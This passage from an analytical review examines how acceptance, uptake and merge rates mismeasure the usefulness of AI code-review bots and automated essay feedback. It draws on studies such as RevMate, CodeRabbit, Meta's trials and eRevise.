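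The 59 reviewers accepted 8.1% of 418 comments at Mozilla and 7.2% of 1,185 at Ubisoft. Reviewers who ignored a comment could still mark it as a useful tip for themselves or the developer. The results differed sharply between functional comments, which concern whether the code works, and refactoring comments, which suggest reorganising or simplifying the code without changing what it does.

| Company and kind of comment | Number | Published | Published or marked as a useful tip |
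|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, refactoring | 66 | 18.2% | 36.4% |
| Mozilla, functional | 331 | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Ubisoft, refactoring | 172 | 18.6% | 25.0% |
| Ubisoft, functional | 1,005 | 5.2% | 29.0% |

A developer could therefore raise RevMate's acceptance rate by making it suggest more refactoring. Whether that would make it more useful depends on why reviewers preferred those comments. They may have found them more valuable, more often correct, or easier to deal with.

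The evidence that refactoring comments are more valuable than functional ones is weak. At Ubisoft, reviewers found functional comments helpful at least as often as refactoring ones, but they usually kept them as tips instead of publishing them. At Mozilla, refactoring comments did better on both publication and helpfulness. Neither measure accounts for how much a comment matters. Reviewers published refactoring comments nearly four times as often, so if a published functional comment is worth more than four times as much as a published refactoring comment, functional comments are worth more per comment shown. This is plausible if some of them prevent serious bugs.

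Correctness probably accounts for part of the difference. Reviewers marked a third of RevMate's comments at Mozilla and 15% at Ubisoft as incorrect, though Olewicki and colleagues don't divide these figures by kind of comment. In the CodeRabbit study, programmers rejected 35.1% of functional comments as invalid, compared with 25.1% of comments on evolvability (how easy the code is to understand and maintain), which include refactoring suggestions. Invalid comments included false alarms and suggestions outside the scope of the pull request.

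But programmers also turned down more of the evolvability comments because they preferred their own approach or had deliberately chosen a compromise. Overall acceptance rates were almost the same, at 36.5% for functional comments and 35.8% for evolvability comments. So a preference for refactoring doesn't hold generally, at least among comments that receive replies.

How easy a comment is to check and act on also seems to matter. A reviewer can often see from a few lines that a name is confusing, but may have to trace code through several files to confirm a bug. Fixing the name is usually quicker too. A rough test is possible because Cynthia and colleagues recorded which comments came with replacement text that a programmer could apply directly. About 67% of evolvability comments included such text, against 42% of functional ones. Overall, programmers resolved or acknowledged acting on evolvability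 comments more often, by roughly seven percentage points. Among comments with replacement text, the gap was under two points (76.1% against 74.4%). Much of the apparent preference for evolvability comments may therefore be a preference for comments with ready-made fixes. The comparison can't prove this, because simple problems are also the easiest ones for a tool to supply a fix for.

Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern across all kinds of comment. Programmers addressed 4.2% of valid AI comments that contained no code and 23.2% of those that were mostly code. The rate for human comments rose as well, from 71% to 90%.

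The Ubisoft data also show how much filtering can change a rate. After reviewers published a RevMate comment, someone later revised the surrounding block of code 73.9% of the time, close to the 73.2% for human comments. But reviewers had already discarded about 93% of RevMate's suggestions. If the 73.9% rate held for all the published comments, only about 5% of the original suggestions were published and followed by a nearby change. Both 74% and 5% would be accurate if the denominator were clear. The 74% may include many unrelated changes, since the researchers didn't measure how often programmers revised blocks that had received no comment.

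### What the counts are good for

Counts are most reliable for finding comments that programmers ignored. In the study by Sun and colleagues, 97% of the comments from one tool, code-review-gpt, concerned files that didn't change before the merge, so those comments led to no improvement in those files. A high acceptance or resolution rate doesn't by itself show that comments improved the code, because the comments may not have caused the changes and the changes may not have made the code better.

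A count can also track one tool over time if its publisher keeps the definition fixed. Between September 2023 and September 2025, the share of replies accepting CodeRabbit's suggestions rose by about half a percentage point a month, and the share of rejections citing invalid suggestions fell. Both trends are consistent with the tool improving, and they are more informative than a comparison with Copilot's closed threads. But functional comments became more common over the same period, and the users may have changed. A team that wants to know whether an update helped should therefore compare similar projects and the same kinds of comment, and report the number of comments.

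Rejections can help identify noise. False alarms made up 43.3% of the rejections of CodeRabbit's comments, and Lin and colleagues attribute about as many of these to misreading the code under review as to misunderstanding the wider system. These two kinds of error need different fixes. Another 23.7% of rejections concerned deliberate compromises by the programmer, such as leaving out error handling in a prototype. A tool could avoid some of these if it had information about the purpose of the pull request. Timing can also create noise. Programmers using the most common tool in the study by Sun and colleagues addressed 12.8% of its valid comments when they had asked for the review and 6.8% when it ran automatically.

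Removing the noise automatically is riskier. Lin and colleagues trained small language models to predict which comments programmers would reject, so that a tool could withhold them. In a test, the best model caught 87% of the comments that programmers had rejected, and 68% of the comments it flagged had been rejected. Suppose a team applied it to 100 comments, of which programmers would reject 56. The model would withhold about 72. The acceptance rate would rise substantially, but programmers would not see about 23 of the 44 comments they would have accepted or discussed.

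## Whether accepted comments improved the code

A programmer who acts on a comment may fix the fault, fix only part of it, or fix it in a way that makes the rest of the file harder to follow. Acceptance counts do not distinguish between these outcomes. A few studies have also examined the code or the project afterwards.

### Closing a thread and repairing a fault

Alenezi's example of parse_quantity, a function that should accept only positive quantities, shows that a comment's status may not match the state of the fault it describes. The table shows all five versions of the function, along with the result of rerunning the reviewer's own test with −3.

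| Version | What the programmer did | Accepts −3? | Accepts 0? | Fault | Rule based on changed lines | Test of −3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | Nothing yet | Yes | Yes | Present | Open | Fails |
| r1 | Reformatted the line | Yes | Yes | Present | Resolved | Fails |
| r2 | Rejected negative numbers | No | Yes | Present | Resolved | Passes |
| r3 | Moved the check to a correct helper function | No | No | Repaired | Resolved | Passes |
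| r4 | Changed the helper | No | Yes | Present | Resolved | Passes |

The fault is absent only at r3. The rule based on changed lines gives the right answer at r3 only because it had already given that answer, for no good reason, at r1. Running the reviewer's example is a better check, though it misses the problem with zero. The thread's status is no more reliable than the rule, since someone can close a thread at any version and it can stay closed after the fault returns.

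Alenezi ran a hidden set of tests on every version of all 441 synthetic histories to check whether the fault was still present. The changed-lines rule was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where it was, but that rate depends heavily on the mix of scripted edits. The rule was wrong for all 194 purely cosmetic edits and for none of the 137 cases in which the fault was left untouched. Without those 137 cases, the rate would have been 93%. To find out how the rule performs in real projects, Alenezi proposes that two people independently judge about 300 concerns from at least 15 projects.

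The experiment is more informative about how much testing is needed to check a repair. When Alenezi tested only the reviewer's example, 37% of the faulty versions still passed, compared with 11% with three tests per comment and under 3% with five. Testing until the first pass and then stopping caught none of the faults that came back. What counted as a repair was also somewhat unclear. Alenezi had an AI agent write a separate set of tests from the comments and the original code, without seeing the hidden tests, and the two sets gave different results for 92 of 1,284 versions. One difference depended on whether a comment asking for a "dotted domain" in an email address ruled out a dot at the end.

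### What adopted suggestions did to the files

Fixing one fault can still make a file worse overall, for instance by making it longer and more complex. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects, focusing on comments that supplied replacement code. Programmers adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 suggestions from people and 16.6% of the 88,011 from AI agents.

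A suggestion counted as adopted only if the programmer changed the exact line, the new code resembled the suggestion more than the original, and the change remained until someone merged the pull request. A suggestion therefore counted as unadopted if the programmer accepted the point but wrote a different fix. The team read 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn a response. Programmers had written a different fix for 24.0% of them, and another 28.7% were incorrect.

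The team analyzed 3,467 adopted human suggestions and 5,518 adopted AI ones. For each, they took the file as it stood before the change and applied only the lines connected with that suggestion, which kept the programmer's other edits out of the result. They then ran software that computes 111 measures of code structure.

| Average change per adopted suggestion | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +0.087 | +0.241 |
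| Executable statements | +0.033 | +0.093 |
| Functions | +0.003 | +0.010 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | −0.063 | +0.044 |

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a piece of code, so each added "if" or loop usually raises it by one. Nine of the 111 measures differed significantly between human and AI suggestions, and all nine concerned size or complexity. Coupling (how much parts of a program depend on one another) and cohesion (how well the contents of one part belong together) did not differ significantly.

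The differences between AI and human suggestions were tiny. The code gained about one line for every four AI suggestions that programmers adopted, and one path for every 23. It lost one path for every 16 human suggestions they adopted. Zhong and colleagues still take the results as a reason to check AI suggestions carefully for harm to maintainability.

Added complexity is not always bad, either. Fixing a bug often means adding a check, which adds a line and a path. In Alenezi's example, the faulty function is simpler than the repaired one. The team classified about 38% of the AI suggestions as concerning defects, compared with 2% of the human ones. AI suggestions may therefore have added complexity because more of them fixed bugs. Comparing bug fixes only with other bug fixes would test this, but the published averages combine every kind of suggestion. They also combine different tools,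 and adopted suggestions from one of these, Greptile, lowered complexity by nearly one path on average.

The team acknowledges that these measures don't capture security holes, the project's overall design or how prone the code is to faults. These are among the main reasons to review code. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" can prevent a serious bug without changing any of the 111 measures.

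### Faster decisions in a million pull requests

Effects on a whole project might show up in how its reviews go. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, followed 207 projects through 1.02 million pull requests. They divided each project's history into three periods: before any AI review, starting with its first language model reviewer, and starting with its first AI agent (a reviewer that can also search the project and run tools). They then sorted the projects by how quickly they adopted AI review.

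| Projects | Days to a decision per 1,000 changed lines, before AI | Change by the agent period | Pull requests with a warning sign, before AI | Change by the agent period, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual adoption | 8.5 | −2.5* | 83.8% | +2.0 |
| Early, heavy use of language models | 5.4 | −0.1 | 83.6% | +4.4* |
| Little use until agents, then rapid | 10.4 | −4.5* | 81.0% | +2.5 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Decisions became faster in two of the three groups, but review quality didn't improve in any.

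"Quality" here means the absence of six warning signs in the review process, which the team calls review smells. A pull request has a smell if it changes more than 500 lines, its description lacks context, the decision takes more than two days, reviewers request changes more than three times, nobody but the author takes part, or the same reviewer handles at least half of that author's pull requests. The team didn't count faults in the code, though large changes and slow decisions may well let more of them through.

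The last sign accounts for most of the apparent decline. It appeared in 16% of pull requests that only people reviewed and in 53% of those involving agents. A bot that reviews everything in a project will always handle at least half of each author's pull requests, so installing one triggers this sign. The sign exists because relying on one colleague can narrow the range of criticism. Relying on one bot may narrow it too, but the count doesn't measure that.

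The measure of speed also has a weakness: it divides by the number of changed lines, so a two-day decision looks twice as fast if the change is twice as large. In the two groups that sped up, reviews involving agents tended to concern larger changes. Some of the gain is probably real, because reviews that agents started, or in which several agents took part, were also less likely to exceed two days, whatever the size of the change.

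Faster reviews could be less careful. In 75% to 95% of these reviews, an agent posted a summary and a person answered with one short comment. One reviewer wrote that they couldn't reproduce the bug but the change looked reasonable, and the project merged it. The records don't show whether the agent inspected the change well enough to make a longer reply unnecessary or the person trusted the agent too readily.

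### Merge rates

A merge is at least a decision about the whole change, and every project records it. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared merge rates for pull requests written by AI coding agents. Projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only review bots had commented on (127 of 281) and 68.4% of those that only people had commented on (804 of 1,176). Where both had commented, the rates were between 61% and 68%. The paper concludes that bots can't effectively replace human reviewers.

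The comparison can't establish that human review caused the gap in merge rates, because reviewers weren't assigned at random. Maintainers are more likely to spend time on changes the project wants. Suppose reviews had no effect, and projects merged 80% of promising changes and 30% of poor ones. If three-quarters of the changes people commented on were promising, projects would merge 67.5% of them. If only 30% of the changes that only bots reviewed were promising, projects would merge 45%. Selection alone could therefore produce a gap almost exactly as large as the observed one.

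The groups differ in other ways as well. Bots in this data never approved a change or formally requested revisions, so the researchers compared only pull requests that had received nothing but comments, which excluded changes that people had explicitly approved. A fifth of the bot-only pull requests were still open, compared with a tenth of the others. Among those that had reached a decision, the rates were 56% for the bot-only group and 76% for the others.

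Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that noisy comments led people to abandon changes. They took the 98 bot-only pull requests that closed without a merge and searched the comments for words indicating a serious issue. In 60% of these pull requests, fewer than about a third of the comments contained such words. But they didn't run the same search on the 127 bot-only pull requests that projects merged. If those comments were just as noisy, noise wouldn't explain why the other 98 weren't merged.

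A higher merge rate isn't necessarily better, either. A critic that finds a fatal flaw has done its job when the project rejects the change, and projects can raise their merge rates by checking less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. After ten months they had nearly reached the target, but each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The company had to undo or repair merged changes no more often than before, but those counts leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet.

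Some faults surface only after a merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged pull requests written by AI agents needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human-written ones. At the time of the merge, the records of pull requests that later needed a fix looked much like those of the others.

### Why records can't supply the comparison

Better measures of the code would solve only part of the problem, because records don't show what would have happened without a comment. If a colleague or an automatic test would have caught the same bug the next morning, the comment saved only a few hours, but the record would be the same if the comment had prevented a failure for thousands of users.

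Researchers can compare changes that received comments with changes that didn't, but bots comment when they find something wrong, so the changes without comments probably had fewer faults to begin with. Code that received comments could therefore end up worse on average even if every comment helped. Comparing a project before and after it installs a bot avoids this problem, but other things change in the meantime. For example, the 207 projects in the million-pull-request study adopted AI reviewers during the same years that programmers began using AI to write much more of their code.

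He and colleagues used a more careful design to study AI coding tools. They measured how much programmers' monthly output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Early adopters had been far more productive than their colleagues even before adopting AI, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have credited that difference to the tools. With the adjustment, output rose by about 12% when a programmer started using AI and kept rising with further use. But programmers chose when to start, and one who started at the beginning of a busy project would appear to have benefited from the tool. For this reason, He and colleagues say they can't determine the exact size of the effect. The same problem arises when a team installs a review bot because bugs have been increasing.

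Randomly choosing which pull requests receive the bot's comments would remove this problem. A company could then compare later faults, repairs and working time across all pull requests, including those that programmers abandon. However, a programmer who learns from a comment on one pull request may avoid the same mistake in another that the bot doesn't review, which makes the comments look less useful than they are. Randomly assigning whole teams instead avoids most of this effect, but it requires many teams.

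### Meta's trials

Meta has run trials of this kind, though not of comments written by AI. The system in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* responds to a human reviewer's comment by writing a patch, a proposed code change that the programmer can accept. In October and November 2024, the company compared reviews with these patches against reviews without them. Pull requests with patches spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at them. The time from publication to closing rose by 3.0%, which could have been due to chance.

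The patches were supposed to save programmers' time, but reviewers could see them too and felt responsible for checking them. Meta therefore ran another trial in which reviewers saw the patches only if they chose to expand them. This time review time rose by 0.4%, and none of the three measures of time changed significantly. The published p-value implies that the result is compatible with anything from a 4% reduction to a 5% increase, so the new design may not have fixed the problem.

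Programmers accepted patches for 10.7% of the comments that called for a change in the first trial and 10.5% in the second, so the acceptance rate alone showed almost no difference between the designs. That rate doesn't measure the extra work, which fell on the reviewers. Meta found it only because it had a control group and measured reviewers' time. An AI critic could create similar extra work for everyone who has to read its comments, including the ones they reject.

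Neither trial measured whether the code improved, but another at Meta came closer. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure for the 5% of changes that a model rated most likely to cause a failure. For a randomly chosen group among more than 15,000 such changes, the system assigned an additional human reviewer and warned the programmer if they tried to merge without an expert's approval. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%.

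Random assignment makes it reasonable to credit the procedure with that improvement. But the outcome is a proxy, because the model that flagged the changes also judged the final versions. Programmers could have revised their code in ways that lowered the score without making failures less likely.

Counting actual faults would avoid this, but they are rare enough to require a large trial. Suppose 4.5% of merged changes need a fix within 30 days, as in *Who Finishes the Job?*, and a critic would cut that to 3.6%. A trial would need about 7,500 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if changes by the same programmer tend to have similar faults. Meta can collect that many, but a team that merges 50 changes a week would need almost six years.

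## Coding revisions against the feedback that prompted them

Education researchers can judge an essay as soon as the writer hands it in. They read the drafts from before and after the feedback, list every change between them, and decide whether each change followed the feedback and whether it improved the essay. Studies of code review rarely do this, because a fault in code may take weeks to appear.

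One well-documented case is eRevise, a web program that comments on essays by American pupils aged about 10 to 12. It is simpler than a language model. It counts the pieces of evidence in an essay, estimates how specific they are, and selects from messages written in advance by experts, such as "Use more evidence from the article". *Annotation and Classification of Evidence and Reasoning Revisions in Argumentative Writing* (Afrin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) develops a coding scheme from both drafts of 143 pupils' essays. The pupils followed along as a teacher read out an article about a project to fight poverty in Sauri, Kenya, then wrote about whether its author made a convincing case that people could win that fight within their lifetime.

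### How to code a revision

The researchers first split both drafts into sentences and matched them by hand. They paired each unchanged or reworded sentence with its earlier version. If a sentence appeared in only one draft, they paired it with a blank, which marked it as an addition or a deletion. A sentence that a pupil had moved counted as one deletion and one addition. They found 1,475 changes, about ten per pupil.

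Next they labelled the purpose of each change. Surface changes affect wording, grammar or sentence order, while content changes affect claims, evidence, reasoning or counterarguments. Annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75. eRevise had commented only on evidence and reasoning, so the team kept the 386 changes to evidence and the 389 to reasoning and excluded the other 700. This connects changes to feedback only loosely, because if a pupil received a message about adding evidence and also rewrote an explanation, the scheme would include both changes.

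The team then gave each remaining change a code for what the sentence contributed to the argument. Two of the eleven codes describe what the feedback was meant to produce: relevant evidence, and reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. For example, a pupil arguing that conditions in Sauri had been bleak added that the hospitals had no medicine. This was relevant evidence, so the revision was desirable. Another pupil added a sentence about malaria making adults ill and killing children, but the essay already said so. The team coded this as repeated evidence, which is undesirable, although it looks like an answer to "Use more evidence".

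To assign these codes, a rater needs to read the changed sentence in the context of the whole essay. *Predicting the Quality of Revisions in Argumentative Writing* (Liu, Litman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two pupils added the same sentence about how hard it was for children to concentrate without a midday meal. One essay had already mentioned that the children couldn't concentrate because they had no lunch, so the addition achieved nothing. In the other essay, it was new and relevant.

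Two raters separately coded 33 of the essays, with a kappa of 0.83 for evidence and 0.72 for reasoning. Agreement was probably lower for reasoning because a rater can look up whether a detail comes from the article but has to judge whether an explanation really connects it to the claim. The raters had also written the rules while reading these essays, so they may have agreed more often than newcomers would. However, when Liu and colleagues later used the scheme on 596 essays, a second trained annotator recoded about a fifth of them, and the kappas between the two annotators ranged from 0.80 to 0.89.

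Agreement on the codes was high, but Liu and colleagues automatically converted each code into "successful" or "unsuccessful", even though a code describes the sentence and not what the pupil did with it. In one of their examples, a pupil's deletion of irrelevant evidence was labelled "unsuccessful", while the same pupil's deletion of an explanation linking evidence to the claim was labelled "successful". Both labels seem backwards. Deletions made up about a sixth of the 3,267 coded revisions. Reversing all of their labels would lower the overall success rate only from 61% to 59%, but software trained on the original labels would learn to misjudge deletions.

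### Many attempts and few substantive improvements

The sentence codes don't show how much the whole essay improved. For that, Afrin's team used scores from an earlier analysis of the same essays, in which researchers had compared each pupil's two drafts and the feedback that the pupil received. The scale has four levels:

- 0: the pupil did not attempt to implement the feedback
- 1: the pupil attempted to, but evidence and reasoning did not improve
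- 2: they improved slightly
- 3: they improved substantively

Two researchers independently scored 35 of the essays, with a kappa of 0.77. The earlier analysis, *eRevis(ing)* (Wang, Matsumura and colleagues, 2020), found that most pupils made changes in line with the feedback but few of these changes substantively improved the essay. Pupils asked to add evidence often repeated what they had already written or used something from outside the article. Many of those asked for an explanation restated the evidence, added a short conclusion, or explained in general terms how evidence supports claims.

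Another 20% of pupils made no attempt to follow the feedback and mostly adjusted wording or mechanics. Only ten pupils (7%) left all their evidence and reasoning unchanged, so counting any change to evidence or reasoning as uptake would have put uptake at 93% of pupils instead of 80%. At least 18 pupils must have changed a sentence of evidence or reasoning in a way that the raters didn't recognise as an attempt to follow the feedback.

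The table shows how the number of revisions with each code correlated with the improvement score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together exactly along a straight line, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship.

| Code | What the sentence does | Revisions | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All evidence revisions** | | 386 | 0.15 |
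| Relevant | Supports the claim with a detail from the article | 239 | 0.20* |
| Repeated | Restates a detail from the first draft | 74 | 0.00 |
| Irrelevant | Gives a detail that doesn't support the claim | 43 | 0.06 |
| Minimal | Slightly alters existing evidence | 20 | 0.06 |
| Outside the article | Uses other material, such as an uncle's poverty | 10 | 0.07 |
| **All reasoning revisions** | | 389 | 0.30* |
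| Linked | Explains how the evidence supports the claim | 121 | 0.41* |
| Not linked | Explains something else about the evidence | 85 | Not significant |
| Commentary | Makes an unrelated, often personal, remark | 75 | Not significant |
| Paraphrase | Restates the evidence instead of explaining it | 65 | 0.22* |
| Minimal | Slightly alters existing reasoning | 22 | Not significant |
| Generic | Reuses a stock sentence after each piece of evidence | 21 | −0.04 |

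An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation. The total number of reasoning revisions correlated significantly with improvement, but the total number of evidence revisions did not. With only 143 essays, the true correlation could plausibly be from about zero to 0.3 for evidence revisions and from about 0.15 to 0.45 for reasoning revisions, so the result doesn't prove that reasoning revisions matter more.

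The contrast within each group is more informative. Pupils who added many linked explanations tended to improve, but those who repeated evidence did not, although both made many revisions. The codes for "relevant" and "linked" also include deletions, and counting only additions raises their correlations to 0.25 and 0.45. When Afrin and colleagues combined the codes in one statistical model, deleting relevant evidence was associated with a lower score. The model explained 32% of the variation in improvement scores, compared with 6% for a model that used only evidence revisions. The 32% is probably too high because the team selected the predictors and measured the fit on the same essays.

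A more basic problem is that the improvement score includes how far the pupil followed the feedback, so it isn't an independent measure of whether following the feedback improves essays. A pupil who ignored eRevise but wrote a much clearer opening would score 0, while one who tried to add evidence and failed would score 1, even if the essay was no better. Pupils who made no relevant revisions could hardly score above 0, so part of any correlation between revisions and improvement comes from the scoring itself.

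Afrin and colleagues expected paraphrases to be of little use because they restate evidence without explaining it, yet paraphrases correlated with improvement. They point out that two of the feedback messages included an instruction to use one's own words. Paraphrasing may have improved the essays, or the raters may have given credit for following the instruction. Whether paraphrases count as desirable also affects how successful the pupils appear. Relevant evidence and linked reasoning account for 46% of the coded revisions, and including paraphrases raises this to 55%.

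In *Contributions to Research on Automated Writing Scoring and Feedback Systems*, Wang, Matsumura and colleagues (2022) found little improvement in a score that didn't depend on the feedback. The average for overall use of evidence, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 2.62 to 2.72, which could have been due to chance. About a fifth of pupils already had the top score and so couldn't improve. The number of pieces of evidence and their specificity rose significantly, but eRevise used these two features to choose its feedback messages.

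None of these figures measures quality gain as defined here, because every class in the study used eRevise, leaving none for comparison. Wang's team acknowledges that scores could have risen simply because pupils had more time to work. In a later year, essays improved more in classes where teachers gave substantive help while pupils used the program, and most among pupils who asked for help and received it. This fits Helm and Hesse's argument that feedback needs support from teachers, though keener pupils may also have been more likely to ask for help.

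### Coding each comment instead of each change

The eRevise scheme starts from a change and classifies what it contributed. Researchers can also start from a comment and look for a change that addresses it, as Nelson and Schunn did with history papers. This gives an uptake rate in the usual sense, and researchers can then use a second code to record whether the change helped.

Patchan and colleagues analysed more than 7,500 comments that 189 undergraduates on a large introductory course received from other students on their papers. They coded each comment for praise, a description of the problem, a suggested solution, a location in the text, and its focus. The focus could be low-level prose such as grammar, high-level prose such as the clarity of the main idea, or the substance of the paper. They then coded whether the writer had implemented the comment and whether the revision improved the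 paper.

Writers were more likely to implement comments that gave a location, but those comments were less likely to lead to an improvement. They were less likely to implement comments on high-level prose, but these were more likely to lead to an improvement when implemented, as were comments on substance. Praise for the paper overall was the only other feature that made implementation more likely. Suggesting a solution and softening the criticism with praise both made it less likely. Writers who know exactly where a fault is may repair that sentence without looking for the same fault elsewhere, which could explain the result on location. Developers who relied on uptake could therefore favour the wrong comments, just as they would rank critic A above critic B.

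The best critic may also depend on the reviser. In another part of the same project, Patchan and Schunn (2016), in *Understanding the Effects of Receiving Peer Feedback for Text Revision*, randomly assigned students to receive all their comments from either stronger or weaker writers. Weaker writers often benefited more from weaker reviewers' comments, while stronger writers benefited equally from both. The study had no group without feedback, so it doesn't show how much either kind of reviewer helped compared with no feedback.

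Wu and Schunn found evidence that revisers can recognise good advice in *When peers agree, do students listen?* (2020). They studied 107 students, aged 17 on average, at six American secondary schools. Each student wrote an essay analysing a short text, received anonymous comments from four classmates, and revised the essay. Wu and Schunn divided the comments into separate points, discarded praise and summaries, and used Microsoft Word's document comparison tool to find what had changed. They counted a comment as implemented if the writer appeared to have attempted a response, whether or not the attempt worked (kappa 0.74).

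Two writing experts also rated the quality of each comment by what would happen if the writer followed it. High-quality comments would raise the essay's score on the marking criteria, and medium-quality ones would improve the essay without raising its score. Low-quality comments would have no effect, do harm, or do some of each. Agreement on these ratings was lower, with a kappa of 0.69. The ratings estimate each comment's potential effect and don't measure whether the student's revision improved the essay.

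Students implemented 61% of the comments in the main analysis. The odds of implementation were 1.68 times as high for comments of high or medium quality as for low-quality ones, after controlling for how often classmates had made the same point, how they had phrased it, and several characteristics of the writer. If a student would implement half of the low-quality comments, this ratio implies that they would implement about 63% of the better ones. Uptake therefore gives some information about quality, but not much.

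Repetition had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by 2.14 with each step from one mention to two and from two to three or more. It had this effect for bad advice as well as good. Wu and Schunn examined 143 repeated low-quality comments that students had implemented. In 104 cases, a better comment had addressed the same issue, so the student may have followed that one, and the coder would have credited both. In the other 39, all the comments on the issue were of low quality. A team that installs several AI reviewers could have the same problem, since the reviewers' agreement might persuade programmers to make a change even when all the reviewers share the same mistake.

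These results appear to conflict with those of Patchan and colleagues, who found that writers favoured some comments that were less likely to improve their papers. But Wu and Schunn had too few comments on grammar and other low-level matters to include them in the main analysis. Their result shows that students can distinguish between better and worse comments on arguments and organisation, but it doesn't test whether students would rather correct low-level errors than rethink an argument. Only 10% of the excluded comments were of high quality, compared with 35% of those kept, though this difference is partly due to the marking criteria, which mostly concerned higher-level matters.

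The two studies also had different results for phrasing. Patchan and colleagues found that suggesting a solution reduced implementation. Wu and Schunn found that it made no significant difference, but that explaining the problem increased implementation (odds ratio 1.51). Nelson and Schunn had found higher implementation when reviewers offered solutions. A rule for wording comments that worked in one class could easily fail in another.

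### Letting software do the coding

Comparing two drafts sentence by sentence takes too long when there are thousands of essays, so researchers have tried to automate it. *eRevise+RF* (Liu, Litman and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version of eRevise that codes each revision and gives the pupil feedback on it, for instance by pointing out that the added evidence resembles what was already there. The program matches the sentences in the two drafts, discards surface changes, separates evidence from reasoning, and predicts whether each revision succeeded. In 2024, 406 pupils used it.

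Liu and colleagues compared the program's labels with those of trained annotators using the F1 score, which combines the share of the program's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The program scored 0.96 for separating content from surface changes, but only 0.66 for separating evidence from reasoning and 0.70 for predicting success. Most of its errors in predicting success were failed revisions that it labeled successful. An automatic count of successful revisions would therefore tend to be too high, and some pupils would be told that a failed revision had worked. The program used ChatGPT to separate evidence from reasoning and a much smaller model to predict success. Newer models may do better at both tasks.

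An automatic measure can still be useful if it is wrong by the same amount each time. The program found an average of 2.56 pieces of evidence in first drafts and 3.19 in second drafts, while the annotators found 2.20 and 2.79. It overcounted in both, but its estimate of the increase, 0.63, was close to the annotators' 0.59. The program could also be useful for comparing two critics, provided that it overcounted by the same amount for both.

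A much larger study, *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), linked comments to changes automatically. It analysed 28,977 pairs of drafts and revisions by 10,195 pupils, taken from a writing platform used in 120 Chinese schools between 2023 and 2025. A language model suggested improvements to each draft, and a teacher then deleted, edited or added to the suggestions before the pupil saw them. The pupil couldn't see which parts the model had written and which the teacher had.

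The software had to decide who wrote each suggestion, which sentences had changed, and whether the changes answered the suggestion. It used a similarity threshold for each decision:

| Decision | What the software compares | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the suggestion | The final suggestion and the model's original ones | Above 0.75, it counts as the model's; otherwise it counts as the teacher's |
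| Whether a sentence changed | Each revised sentence and its closest match in the draft | Below 0.95, it counts as changed |
| Whether the pupil adopted the suggestion | The suggestion and all the changed sentences | Above 0.5, it counts as adopted |

For the first and last decisions, the software converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that sentences on similar subjects get similar lists. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between changed sentence i and suggestion j. The software gives each changed sentence a weight

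wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ / 0.1) / Σₖ exp(sₖⱼ / 0.1),

and calculates the match for suggestion j as

Mⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ.

The uptake rate is the number of suggestions with M above 0.5, divided by the number of suggestions the pupil received. Suppose a pupil changed three sentences, and their similarities to a suggestion are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. The weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, which gives a match M of 0.68, so the suggestion counts as adopted. Because the weights rise steeply with similarity, the closest sentence largely determines the match.

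By this measure, pupils adopted 84.7% of the model's suggestions and 91.9% of the teachers'. These uptake rates are among the highest in the studies discussed so far, but the measure checks whether a changed sentence is about the same subject as the suggestion, not whether the pupil followed the suggestion. If a pupil is advised to describe a grandmother's kitchen in more detail and instead shortens a sentence about the kitchen, the software may count the suggestion as adopted. It could also miss a pupil who follows advice to vary sentence length, because the new sentences needn't be about sentence length. It looks for changes only among sentences in the revised draft, so it can't directly detect that a pupil followed advice to delete something.

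The threshold for counting a sentence as changed is also low. If the software compares sentences character by character, replacing one character makes any sentence of fewer than 20 characters count as changed. Sentences in these essays averaged about nine tokens (words or parts of words), so small corrections could often count as changes. Wang, Yang and colleagues checked the software's labels for emotions and moral themes against human labels, with kappas of 0.61 and 0.67, but they don't describe a similar check of the adoption rule. Having people judge a few hundred suggestions would show how many of the adoptions were real.

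The dataset includes only pupils who submitted a revision, which raises the rates further. If 48% of pupils on the Chinese platform had ignored their feedback, as in the study by Jansen, Horbach and Meyer, the uptake rate for the model's suggestions across all pupils would be about 44%, not 84.7%.

The difference between teachers and the model is also hard to interpret. Pupils may have adopted more of the teachers' suggestions because those suggestions were better. But teachers may also have included more wording that pupils could copy, which would raise the similarity score. Wang, Yang and colleagues describe the difference as a "trust premium" for teachers, which is odd because the pupils didn't know which suggestions came from a teacher.

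Teachers' grades rose from an average of 75.17 out of 100 for the drafts to 80.34 for the revisions, and the language model's grades rose by almost the same amount. The study had no control group of pupils who revised without suggestions, so some or all of the increase could have come from a second attempt at the essay. Teachers had also seen the draft and approved the suggestions before they graded the revision, and may have given credit for following those suggestions.

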